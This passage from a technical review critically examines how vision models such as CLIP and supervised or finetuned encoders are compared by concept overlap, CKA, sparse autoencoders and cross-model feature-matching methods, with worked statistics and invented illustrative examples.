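| YFCC-15M | 6.4 |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles and descriptions | 10.5 |
| ImageNet-Captions, titles, descriptions and tags | 4.5 |

Adding tags affected the concept count and also more than halved the average for this measure. The two ResNet-101s scored 3.5 and 7.8, and the ViT-B models scored between 11.1 and 16.0.

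Together with the concept counts, these averages show that each counted concept passes along several directions on average. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has 512 directions with an average of 14.5 concepts each, or about 7,400 passes in total. These passes are spread over 702 concepts, so each concept passes along about 11 directions on average. The average is about six for OpenAI's ResNet-50, which has 1,024 numbers in its representation. Luck can't explain these averages, because even a concept with only ten positive images would be expected to pass by chance along fewer than one of 512 directions.

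The singular vectors are perpendicular, so the ones that match "street" can't be near-copies of a single direction. More likely, many different properties can each separate streets from random other images. One direction might respond to outdoor scenes, another to buildings and a third to vehicles, and "street" could match all three.

The averages are also hard to interpret as polysemanticity, because the measure doesn't check whether the concepts that share a direction are unrelated. A direction that responds to indoor scenes could be counted as encoding many of Broden's 468 scenes while representing only one general property. A better version would first group concepts that tend to appear in the same images, then count the groups along each direction. It should also cover the finetuned and supervised models. Crabbé and colleagues report the average only for zero-shot models, so we can't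 tell whether those models' directions are less specific than the others'.

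## Measuring the overlap between concept sets

Two models with the same concept count may encode different concepts, so a comparison also has to show which concepts they share. Counting the shared concepts is easy, but deciding how many to expect is hard, because large sets overlap more than small ones and some concepts are easy for almost any model to encode.

### Intersection, Jaccard index and containment

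Let A and B be the concept sets of two models, and let |A| be the number of concepts in A. The intersection A ∩ B contains the concepts in both sets, and the union A ∪ B contains those in at least one. Two common measures divide the intersection by different totals:

Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

They can disagree when the sets differ in size, as in this invented example:

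| Sizes of A and B | Intersection | Jaccard index | Share of A found in B | Share of B found in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 and 450 | 300 | 0.50 | 67% | 67% |
| 300 and 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, each model has 150 concepts that the other lacks. In the second, B has all of A's concepts and 300 more. The Jaccard index is the same in both cases, and only containment shows that A's set lies inside B's in the second row.

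The Jaccard index also can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by that of the larger. OpenAI's ResNet-50 has 507 concepts before finetuning and 311 after, so the index could be at most 0.61, even if finetuning added no new concepts. Containment is better for measuring whether finetuning removed concepts or replaced them.

Set sizes also affect what a given value means. Suppose two models each encode 800 of 1,000 concepts. They must share at least 600, so their Jaccard index can't fall below 0.6, and a value of 0.6 means that they overlap as little as possible. If two models encode 320 concepts each and share 240, the index is again 0.6, but chance would give an overlap of only about 102. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, describe this problem in ecology, where researchers ask whether two species tend to live in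 the same places. They propose a measure called affinity:

α = ln[(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₂ / (1 − p₂))]

For concept sets, p₁ is the probability that B contains a concept that A contains, and p₂ is the probability that B contains a concept that A lacks. Affinity is 0 when the sets are independent, whatever their sizes. Using affinity instead of the Jaccard index can change a study's conclusions. When Mainali and colleagues used it to reanalyse plant records from 16 Tuscan islands, the published relationship between the number of species on an island and the change in its plants over time reversed. The R package *CooccurrenceAffinity* calculates affinity.

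### The published overlaps

For each backbone, Crabbé and colleagues drew a Venn diagram comparing the concepts in the model with OpenAI's weights, its finetuned version and the supervised model. The largest region in each diagram contains the concepts common to all three models, ranging from 237 for ResNet-101 to 516 for ViT-B/16.

| Backbone | Common to all three | Share of zero-shot set | Share of finetuned set | Share of supervised set |
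|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 237 | 48% | 73% | 60% |
| ViT-B/16 | 516 | 74% | 93% | 81% |

The number of concepts found only in the zero-shot model ranges from 77 for ViT-B/16 (11% of its zero-shot set) to 105 for ResNet-50 (21%). Most of the finetuned models' concepts also appear in the zero-shot models, as expected from their shared weights.

The figures above also narrowly bound the overlap between the zero-shot and supervised ViT-B/16 models, which were trained separately. Of the zero-shot model's 702 concepts, 516 are common to all three models and 77 are unique to it, so it shares the other 109 with just one other model. The finetuned model has only 39 concepts outside the common 516, so the supervised model must have at least 70 of the 109. The zero-shot and supervised models therefore share between 586 and 625 concepts, or 92% to 98% of the supervised set. Their Jaccard index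 is between 0.78 and 0.88, and their affinity is at least 3.8, which means the odds that the supervised model encodes a concept are at least 46 times as high when the zero-shot model encodes it as when it doesn't.

### Overlap during finetuning

Crabbé and colleagues also tracked the overlap during finetuning. Let Z, F and S be the concept sets of the zero-shot, finetuned and supervised models. The two main quantities are shares of the finetuned set:

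share common to all three = |F ∩ Z ∩ S| / |F|

share common only with the zero-shot model = |(F ∩ Z) \ S| / |F|

Here "\ S" means excluding the concepts in S. One of the paper's set formulas has a misprint and should intersect the finetuned set with the supervised set (F ∩ S). As finetuning continues, the first share grows and the second shrinks.

The ViT-B/16 counts suggest that the finetuned model does not come to resemble the supervised model by picking up concepts from ImageNet's labels. Before finetuning, F is identical to Z, so the concepts common to all three models are those that the zero-shot and supervised models share. There are 586 to 625 of these, or 83% to 89% of the set. After finetuning there are 516, or 93%. The number fell by at least 70, but the share grew because the whole set shrank faster. For ResNet-101, the same reasoning gives a fall from at least 298 concepts to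 237.

Finetuning the ViT-B/16 preserved 83% to 88% of the concepts that the zero-shot model shared with the supervised model, but at most 34% of the others. This may be because ImageNet's labels favour the concepts that a supervised model learns. The concepts that the supervised model misses could also be harder in general. If they only just passed the threshold in the zero-shot model, they would be the first to fall below it after almost any change to the model.

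### The overlap expected from independent sets

Suppose each model's set were a random draw from Broden's 1,197 concepts, made without regard to the other models. The expected number of concepts common to all three would be

1,197 × (|Z| / 1,197) × (|F| / 1,197) × (|S| / 1,197).

This value is about 173 for ViT-B/16, whose sets contain 702, 555 and 635 concepts, and about 44 for ResNet-101, whose sets contain 489, 323 and 397.

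| Backbone | Expected if independent | Observed | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44 | 237 | 323 |
| ViT-B/16 | 173 | 516 | 555 |

*Efficient Test and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2015) shows how to calculate the exact probability of an overlap between three or more independent sets. A full calculation is hardly necessary here, because both observed overlaps are more than 30 standard deviations above the expected ones. The standard deviation is about 6 concepts for ResNet-101 and 9 for ViT-B/16.

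Wang and colleagues also report fold enrichment, the observed overlap divided by the expected overlap, which is 5.4 for ResNet-101 and 3.0 for ViT-B/16. The higher value for ResNet-101 doesn't necessarily mean that the three ResNets have more in common, because the expected overlap for ViT-B/16 is so large that its fold enrichment can't exceed 3.2. A fairer comparison uses the difference between the observed and expected overlap as a percentage of the largest possible difference, which is 69% for ResNet-101 and 90% for ViT-B/16.

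Independence was never plausible for these three models, since the finetuned model starts as a copy of the zero-shot one. Without the finetuned model, the overlap is still larger than expected under independence, though by less. Independent zero-shot and supervised ViT-B/16 models would share about 372 concepts, and the real ones share at least 586.

### When some concepts are easy for every model

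The calculation above treats all concepts as equally likely to enter a set, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found tennis courts far easier to detect than sculptures. If most encoders can detect tennis courts and few can detect sculptures, their concept sets will overlap heavily even if they use different features.

Wang and colleagues tested their method when some elements were more likely to be drawn than others. They repeatedly drew three independent sets of 200, 300 and 400 elements from a population of 1,000, in which 100 elements were twice as likely to be drawn as the rest. At the 5% significance level, the test found a significant overlap in 17.8% of the trials. The excess over 5% disappeared in populations of 10,000. Broden has roughly 1,000 concepts, and probably far more than a tenth of them are easy.

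A simple calculation shows how much of the overlap could arise because some concepts are easier to detect than others. Suppose 560 of the 1,197 concepts are easy, and each ViT-B/16 model detects each of them with probability 0.97, independently of the other two models. Each model then detects about 543 easy concepts. Suppose it also detects the remaining 637 independently, at the rate needed to match its published set size, which is 25% for the zero-shot model, 2% for the finetuned one and 14% for the supervised one. The three models would be expected to share about 511 easy concepts (560 × 0.97³) and less than one hard concept, compared with an observed overlap of 516. For ResNet-101, 260 easy concepts would give an expected overlap of about 240, compared with 237 observed.

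This version of the calculation fits the rest of the Venn diagram less well. It predicts 134 concepts found only in the zero-shot ViT-B/16, and there are 77. A third level of difficulty fixes that:

| Group | Concepts | Zero-shot | Finetuned | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 540 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Medium | 215 | 80% | 12% | 49% |
| Never detected | 442 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The expected figures are now 518 concepts common to all three models and 77 found only in the zero-shot model. Enough groups could reproduce almost any Venn diagram, so the good fit is not evidence that these groups exist. The published totals are compatible with models that have nothing in common except that the same concepts are easy for them.

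Real models agree strongly about which images are easy. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven very different models, including CLIP, a self-supervised model and a recurrent one, on ImageNet's validation images. At least ten of the eleven classified 46.0% of the images correctly, and at least ten misclassified another 11.5%. Only the remaining 42.5% are of much use for telling the models apart. When shown pairs of images, people with no experience of machine learning were 81% accurate at picking the one that was easier for a network, so the difficulty lies at least partly in the images themselves.

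Correcting for set size does not remove the effect of difficulty. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare classifiers by a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. To apply this to concepts, one can replace "right" with "passes the threshold". The zero-shot and supervised ViT-B/16 models have a κ between 0.72 and 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with human observers, points out that κ is a rescaled covariance and measures whether two observers find the same items hard. Shared difficulty would therefore produce a high κ like this. Affinity has the same limitation, because Mainali and colleagues' null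 model assumes every site is equally likely to be occupied.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The remedy is to compare concepts only with others of similar difficulty. A researcher can sort the concepts into bands, calculate the expected overlap within each band, and add up the results:

expected overlap = sum over bands of (z × f × s / n²)

Here n is the number of concepts in a band, and z, f and s are the numbers of those concepts that each of the three models encodes. In the first invented example, using the easy and hard groups as bands would raise the expected overlap from 173 concepts to about 511 and reduce the excess to explain from 343 to about 5.

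The difficulty ratings must come from models outside the comparison. Meding and colleagues removed the images that all or almost all of their models got right or wrong, and found that error consistency between many pairs of models fell close to zero. They argue that the removal didn't cause this automatically, because two models could still have agreed on the remaining images. That is true with many models, but removing unanimous cases still lowers agreement, and lowers it more when there are fewer models. If there were only two, they would disagree on every remaining image. For three concept sets, one could rate each concept by its average score across several outside encoders, ideally trained in various ways. If all of these encoders were supervised, the difficulty bands would reflect what is easy for supervised models.

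The bands should also separate concepts with few images from those with many. All the models are normally tested on the same images, so a small, unrepresentative set can make them pass or fail together. To measure this effect, a researcher could score one model on half of each concept's images and the other model on the other half. Four difficulty levels and three image-count levels would leave about 100 concepts per band on average, enough for a rough estimate.

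The expected overlap is a floor. A ceiling is just as useful, because even two models trained in the same way won't encode identical sets. The obvious way to estimate it is to use a second model of the same kind, trained from different random weights. In Meding and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, error consistency between the original network and one with a different architecture was about 0.7, and it was also about 0.7 when the only change was to allow random variation in the hardware's calculations. Without the second result, the first might have been attributed to architecture.

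In another invented example, two supervised models share 380 concepts, a zero-shot and a supervised model share 350, and the expected overlap within bands is 320. The zero-shot model's overlap is then halfway between the floor of 320 and the ceiling of 380, since (350 − 320) / (380 − 320) = 0.5. Without the ceiling, 350 shared concepts out of about 400 would look like near-complete agreement.

Models trained differently seem to agree less than retrained copies of the same model. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other models, mostly ones between 74% and 78% accurate on ImageNet. They measured how often exactly one model in a pair was right. This happened least often with retrained copies, and increasingly often with models that differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset,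 in that order. Concept sets might behave differently from classification errors, but the same comparison with retrained copies would work for them.

Crabbé and colleagues' collection includes four zero-shot ViT-B/16 models, each trained on a different dataset. Measuring their overlaps with one another would show how much zero-shot models differ when the training data changes, which would give a partial ceiling without further training. A ceiling for the supervised models would need at least one more training run per backbone.

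### Comparing scores instead of sets

With a threshold of 0.9, a concept with AP scores of 0.91 in one model and 0.89 in another counts as unique to the first model, just as a concept with scores of 0.99 and 0.55 does. The single-model regions of a Venn diagram can therefore contain many concepts on which the models barely differ.

Geneticists have had this problem with lists of genes. Weiner, Obermayer and Beule (2022), in *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics*, drew two random groups of 40 people from one dataset, half of them with Covid-19, and looked in each group for genes whose activity differed between infected and uninfected people. They found 563 genes in one group and 410 in the other, but only 132 in both. The groups came from the same population, and a direct test found no gene with a significant difference between them, yet a Venn diagram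 of the two lists would suggest that they respond to the virus differently. Many of the genes that appeared specific to one group had just missed the cut-off in the other. Of the 431 that passed only in the first group, 199 also passed in the full dataset.

The same can happen with concepts. Suppose 300 concepts have a true AP spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95, two models have the same true AP for every concept, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each model would then appear to have about 34 concepts that the other lacks. These errors are equally likely to favor either model, so they can't explain why one has a larger set. A small, uniform advantage could explain it. If one model's AP were 0.02 higher on every concept, it would have about 60 more concepts than the other. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 has 67 more than the supervised one.

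Comparing the scores themselves is better. For each concept, one can subtract one model's best AP from the other's and resample the images to put an interval around the difference. Only concepts whose interval excludes zero should count as different, and the test needs a correction for the number of concepts, since 1,197 tests at the 5% level would give about 60 false differences. A scatter plot of the two models' scores would also show whether the zero-shot model has a small advantage on almost every concept or a large one on a few kinds of concept, two patterns that can produce the same Venn diagram.

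*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes a similar change to error consistency. Its measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that models assign to their answers instead of just whether the answers are right or wrong. The formula doesn't apply directly to AP, which isn't a probability, but the reason for keeping the full scores still applies.

### Do the models share a large pool of features?

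The same 516 Broden concepts pass the threshold in all three kinds of model, far more than would be expected if the sets were independent. Crabbé and colleagues take this overlap to suggest that the models share "a large pool of features" useful for their tasks, but that is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A concept may pass in all three because the encoders learn the same feature for it, or because several different features are each good enough. "Tennis court" could pass along a direction for white lines in one model and along a direction for fenced outdoor areas in another.

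Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about classifiers. Two systems that use the same strategy must make similar errors, but systems with different strategies can make similar errors too, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that models trained on different datasets have overlapping features, but that neither model's features include all of the other's. They joined part of a ResNet-50's representation to part of another model's, keeping the total no longer than the ResNet's own, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The combinations classified ImageNet better than either full representation, and the largest gain came from combining the ResNet with CLIP. When they picked the most varied dimensions from the two representations, pairs of retrained copies needed 2,304 on average to reach 76% accuracy,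 while pairs trained on different datasets needed only 512.

This makes a shared pool of concepts plausible, but a caption-trained and a label-trained encoder can share more than 90% of the label-trained encoder's Broden concepts and still differ substantially. Testing the claim about features requires methods that match features by their activations on the same images, such as the one in *SPARC* (2025).

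## Testing whether a shared concept is a shared feature

Two models that share a concept share a feature only if their directions for that concept respond to the same images because of the same visual properties. The invented scores below show how different two directions for one concept can be. Both directions score all four dog images above all four other images, so both count as "dog" directions, with an average precision (AP) of 1.

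| Image | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog running on grass | 9 | 5 |
| dog playing in a park | 8 | 6 |
| dog asleep on a sofa | 6 | 8 |
| dog's face, close up | 5 | 9 |
| empty lawn | 4 | 1 |
| sheep in a field | 3 | 2 |
| empty sofa | 2 | 3 |
| cat's face, close up | 1 | 4 |

Direction A seems to respond partly to grass, and direction B partly to faces. Both directions separate the images with dogs from those without, but within each group their scores have a correlation of −1. Over all eight images the correlation is 0.46, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement.

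### How finetuning changes the last layer

Nearly all the concepts in OpenAI's finetuned ViT-B/16 are also in the zero-shot model it started from. Crabbé and colleagues also compared zero-shot and finetuned models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no concept labels, and this comparison suggests that finetuning changed the features more than the concept overlap might indicate.

To calculate CKA, one measures how similar the representations of every pair of images are within each model. This gives each model a table with one row and one column per image. CKA then measures how well the two tables agree:

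CKA(A, B) = HSIC(A, B) / √(HSIC(A, A) × HSIC(B, B))

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when pairs of images that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. The denominator scales the result so that 1 means the two models' similarity tables match and 0 means they are unrelated. The formula uses only similarities between images, so the two representations can have different lengths.

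Crabbé and colleagues calculated CKA layer by layer on ImageNet's test images and the sets of unusual images. For many combinations of backbone and training data, CKA dropped sharply in the last layer, which is also where they counted concepts.

CKA can drop sharply even when two models share many concepts. Multiplying every image's score along one direction by ten can lower CKA sharply, because that direction then dominates the similarities between images. The direction still ranks the images in the same order, so every AP along it stays the same. Outlier features, the few very large numbers that finetuning tends to remove from CLIP's representations, could cause such a drop if their values vary from image to image. A low CKA therefore doesn't prove that the features have changed. Even if some have, CKA is a single number for the whole layer, so it can't show whether the features for "dog"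 or "striped" are among them.

### Units that keep or change their label

Network Dissection can follow individual units through finetuning because the finetuned network starts as a copy of the original, so unit 15 in one can be matched to unit 15 in the other. When an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was finetuned on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept the same concept. Finetuning from Places to ImageNet preserved the concept in 135 units.

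When training moved from ImageNet to Places, 117 units changed concept, usually to one that resembled the old one. The old and new concepts had a similar shape for 47 units, a similar texture for 31 and a similar colour for 18. Another 13 units changed to a similar kind of object, and only 8 showed no clear resemblance. Two dog detectors became detectors of horses and cows, which appear in many Places scenes, such as pastures.

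A new label can thus exaggerate how much a unit has changed. Labels can also hide a change, because the threshold for a match is low. A dog detector could switch from responding to dogs' heads to responding to their legs and keep its label. Comparing units by number also works only when one network started from the other's weights. Unit 15 of a zero-shot model doesn't correspond to unit 15 of a supervised one in any special way, so comparing the two models requires first finding which features correspond.

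### Predicting one model's features from another's

One way to find corresponding features is to try to predict them. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare two models one image class at a time:

1. Collect the images that either model assigns to a class, such as "barbell", and cut them into patches.
2. Run the patches through both models and factorise each model's activations as A ≈ UW. The rows of W are ten directions, and each column of U records how strongly one of them is present in every patch. Each direction with its column is a candidate feature, found without labels.
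3. Train a sparse linear regression to predict a column of one model's U from all the activations of the other model.
4. Correlate the predicted values with the real ones. A correlation near 1 means that the second model contains the information needed to reproduce the feature.
5. Repeat the test in the opposite direction, and also predict each model's features from its own activations to see how high the correlation can go.

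A simpler method correlates each feature with its nearest counterpart in the other model. Kondapaneni and colleagues use it for quick comparisons of many layers, but it usually gives lower similarities than regression. If one model has a single feature for dogs' ears and snouts and the other has two separate features, no pair matches well, although both models encode the same information. Regression can combine the two separate features to predict the single one.

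The first test of the method used a deliberately created difference between two models. Two ResNet-18s were trained to classify birds from photographs, some of which had a small pink square added. For one model, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, so it was a useful clue. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it was useless. The first model developed a feature for the pink square, which the second model's activations could not predict (the similarity was about 0). The second model did predict two other eider features well, one for the bird's black and white plumage and one for water. Both models were about 34% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

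Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of models: ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, the small transformer with a large one, and two transformers pretrained on unlabeled images. Most features had a similarity above about 0.6. In every pair except the last, some features that mattered to one model's decisions were hard to predict from the other model.

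For the class "barbell", ResNet-50 had a feature for hands lifting a barbell. The small transformer overpredicted this feature for weight plates and gym equipment and underpredicted it for people's hands. Both models could pass a test for "barbell" with these features. For "strawberry", ResNet-50 couldn't reproduce the transformer's feature for strawberries among other fruit.

Such differences are easy to miss if one looks only at the images that activate a feature most. The regression gives the most weight to the largest values, so the real and predicted features can have the same top images and still be unrelated on all the others. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also show the patches where the prediction is much too high or too low.

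#### The replacement test

A low correlation might come from images that make no difference to the model's classification. To check, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a feature's values with those predicted from the other model, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the original model's classifier. They compared the result with a second replacement using values predicted from the model's own activations. The less similar the feature was across the models, the more the activations differed between the two replacements. The class scores and final classifications also differed more for important features, but even a poor prediction of an unimportant feature did not affect the class scores.

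This links similarity to behaviour, which a concept overlap can't do. The definition of a shared feature is still generous, because the regression can draw on the other model's whole representation, so a high similarity shows only that the feature can be read from it. A low similarity is more informative. Two ResNet-18s trained on the same birds from different random weights had very similar features, so ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the largest differences. But none of the models had learned from captions, so the results don't show how much CLIP shares with a supervised model.

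### One set of features for several models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* compares the caption-trained SigLIP with the image-only DINOv2 and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs one model's representation from a few active units. The universal version has an encoder and a decoder for each model, but the models share one set of 6,144 units.

At each training step, the program picks one model at random and encodes its final-layer activations for a batch of ImageNet images. All three decoders then reconstruct their own models' activations from that code. If DINOv2's activations switch on unit 500, SigLIP's decoder must also use unit 500. This pushes the encoders towards giving each unit the same meaning in every model.

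A unit need not be active in all three models, so one can measure how widely each unit is shared. The first measure, firing entropy, is 1 if a unit fires equally often in all three models and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 units were at the top of this scale. A second group had values around 0.6, roughly as expected for units that fire in two of the models and hardly ever in the third (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63). Few units fired in only one model.

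A unit can fire equally often in all three models but on different images, so the second measure is the share of its activations in one model that occur when it is also active in the other two for the same part of the same image. The table gives the average share for each model. It also gives the percentage of units that closely match (cosine similarity above 0.5) a unit in an ordinary SAE trained on that model alone.

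| Model | Activations shared with both other models | Units also found by a separate SAE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 27% | 26% |
| SigLIP | 34% | 23% |
| ViT, supervised | 33% | 38% |

Even in a system designed to align the models, about two thirds or more of the activations were not shared by all three. Agreement was much higher among the most important units, and roughly the first hundred fired together more than half the time.

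*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* takes DINOv2's lower figure as a sign that SigLIP and the supervised ViT share more with each other, but the measure can't show this because it counts only activations common to all three models. For any given unit, that count is the same for every model, so a lower share means only that the unit fires more often in DINOv2. Counting the activations that SigLIP and the supervised ViT have in common, whether or not DINOv2 shares them, would answer the question. It would also come closer than any published figure to comparing caption training with label training.

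The paper also concludes that the most important features are the most universal. Among units that fired together more than 1,000 times, the correlation between importance and the number of shared activations was 0.89. Some of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured, because importance depends on a unit's average activation, which rises when the unit fires more often, and a unit that fires often has more chances to fire together with its counterparts.

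#### Forcing the same units to be active

*SPARC* aligns the models more strictly. A DINO image encoder and CLIP's image and text encoders share 8,192 units. For each image and its caption, every encoder gives each unit a score. SPARC adds each unit's three scores, keeps the units with the highest totals, and switches off the rest in all three encoders. It is also trained to reconstruct each encoder's activations from the other encoders' codes.

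On Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, the concepts of SPARC's units agreed across the encoders with a Jaccard index of 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal SAE. In SPARC, 84% of units were active in all three encoders and none were active in only one or two. In the universal SAE, 45% were active in all three and 51% in only one or two.

These figures describe how well SPARC aligns its units. They can't be used to estimate how much DINO and CLIP have in common, because the rule guarantees that the encoders select the same units. Suppose one unit scores 9, 1 and 0 in the three encoders and another scores 3, 3 and 3. The totals are 10 and 9, so SPARC ranks the first unit higher even though only one encoder responds to it strongly.

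SPARC is more useful for comparing how strongly each encoder activates a unit, since it keeps the three values separate. In the example, those values would show that mainly one encoder activates the first unit. The reconstructions across encoders are also useful, because a unit that carries no information about CLIP's activations won't help reconstruct them.

A unit with the same number in several encoders may not represent the same concept in each. In a variant trained without the shared selection rule, one unit responded to one type of image in DINO and another type in CLIP's image encoder, and it never responded in the text encoder. The variant was trained with the same reward for reconstructing the other encoders, but this didn't align that unit.

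### Adapting CLIP without changing its weights

Finetuning could give a model new features or change how it uses existing ones. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP ViT-B/16 with versions adapted by MaPLe, a lighter method that adds a few trainable vectors to the inputs of the image and text encoders and to their early layers. MaPLe leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged, so one SAE can analyse the model before and after adaptation.

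Lim and colleagues' SAE has 49,152 units and reads the second-to-last layer of the image encoder. For each class in 11 datasets, they found the units that were active most often before and after adaptation. The table gives the average number per class for four of the datasets, and the accuracy on the classes used for adaptation.

| Dataset | Top units in both | Lost | Gained | Accuracy before and after |
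|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 70%, 74% |
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56%, 88% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53%, 75% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 43%, 73% |

Accuracy on flowers rose by 32 percentage points with almost no change in the most active units. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing features to the right classes. EuroSAT is the main exception, perhaps because satellite images differ so much from the images in the other datasets.

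They also tested whether the units matter to the model by switching them off. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 65% with all the SAE's units available and 68% without the SAE, so the SAE had captured most of what the classifier needs. Switching off the top units for each class severely reduced accuracy, but switching off the same number of random units had little effect. When both models were limited to the same few top units, the adapted model classified more accurately than the original CLIP, so it seems to make better use of the same information.

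Ordinary finetuning changes all the weights, so it could work differently. MaPLe is much less able to create new features in the image encoder, and since it also adapts the text encoder, some of the improvement could come from a better classifier. Lim and colleagues' SAE also takes its input from the layer before the one where CKA often falls sharply in finetuned models. The two results would be compatible if finetuning kept most earlier features and rearranged them at the end of the network, but testing that would require applying a method like Kondapaneni and colleagues' to both layers of a zero-shot model and its finetuned version.

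### Features that recur across 162 models

The studies above compare a handful of models each. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162, including convolutional networks and transformers, and supervised, self-supervised and caption-trained models. They ran the same 22,248 photographs through all of them, 12 for each kind of object in the THINGS collection, and compared the models in four steps:

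1. For each model, calculate the similarity of every pair of images from the distance between their representations in the second-to-last layer. Identical representations have a similarity of 1, and distant ones a similarity near 0.
2. Factorise this table as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension that gives every image a loading. One dimension might have high loadings for animals and another for red things.
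3. For each pair of models, match the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other, one to one, so that the matched loadings agree as closely as possible overall.
4. Average each dimension's agreement with its 161 matches:

universality = (1/161) × Σ cos²(w, w′)

Here w is the dimension's list of loadings and w′ is the matching list in another model. Because the loadings are never negative, even unrelated dimensions have some similarity. Mahner and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the images and measuring how much agreement remained.

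Universality scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even a dimension that every model shared might score below 1, because repeated runs on the same model give different results. The median ceiling from such runs was 0.84, so the highest score was 64% of that ceiling. In 80% of the models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the photographs and the method alone don't explain the agreement.

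#### The shared dimensions are the ones people can name

Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 images with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked them to judge what the images had in common. People found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, they found that the images shared a kind of object or idea, whether or not they also looked alike.

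This suggests that the overlap in Broden concepts overstates how many features the models share. Broden contains only properties with names, and features that people can name are more likely to recur across models. Features without names will rarely be counted, but they aren't necessarily minor. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarities. The loss was unrelated to the dimension's universality, with a correlation of 0.01. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reports that importance and universality are related, but Mahner and colleagues' result is more convincing because their measure of universality doesn't automatically rise with how often a feature is active.

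The high scores of the most universal dimensions may also depend heavily on object categories. In the top tenth, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between kinds of object, and the rest was between photographs of the same kind. Two models could therefore both give dogs higher loadings than cars but rank the dog photographs differently, as in the invented table at the start. Subtracting each category's average loading and recalculating the agreement would show how much remains within categories.

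Some evidence suggests that the universal dimensions capture more than properties specific to neural networks. Models with more of these dimensions tended to be better at predicting the activity of neurons in a visual area of macaque brains (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

#### Do training methods explain what is shared?

Mahner and colleagues averaged each model's 50 scores and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. The average was not related to ImageNet accuracy or model size. The table shows the other main comparisons, with p-values corrected for the number of tests.

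| What differed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained on ImageNet labels | no significant difference (p = 0.33) |
| Task, from removing noise to recognising objects | 23 ResNet-50s from the Taskonomy project | clear difference (p < 0.001), highest for recognising objects and scenes |
| Type of self-supervised training | 10 ResNet-50s | higher for contrastive methods, but not significantly (p = 0.065) |
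| Images alone, captions, or both | 9 ViTs trained on YFCC-15M | lower for captions alone, but not significantly (p = 0.43) |
| Number of training images and classes | 6 pairs trained on ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21K | no difference (p > 0.99) |

They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence supports this better for architecture and dataset size than for the training objective. The comparison of images and captions included only nine models, so it could easily miss a real effect, and the type of training accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation between those models. The Taskonomy result shows that the task can matter, although all of those models scored low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12 against a median of 0.22 for the full set.

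Seven CLIP models with the same backbone but different web datasets had more similar scores than random groups of seven models, so the choice among large web datasets seems to matter little. Very narrow data does matter, since in a separate comparison a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored at least 0.102.

An average score can't show whether a CLIP model and a supervised one share the same dimensions. Each could score 0.22 by resembling a different group of models. Mahner and colleagues have published the loadings for all 162 models, so a researcher could match the caption-trained models directly with the label-trained ones without rerunning them.

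### How much depends on the analysis

A mismatch between two models' features could come from the tool that extracted them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. When SAEs with 131,000 units were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They found the same problem in three language models and with several SAE designs. The problem was worse for the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of units active, than for an older design that penalises activity.

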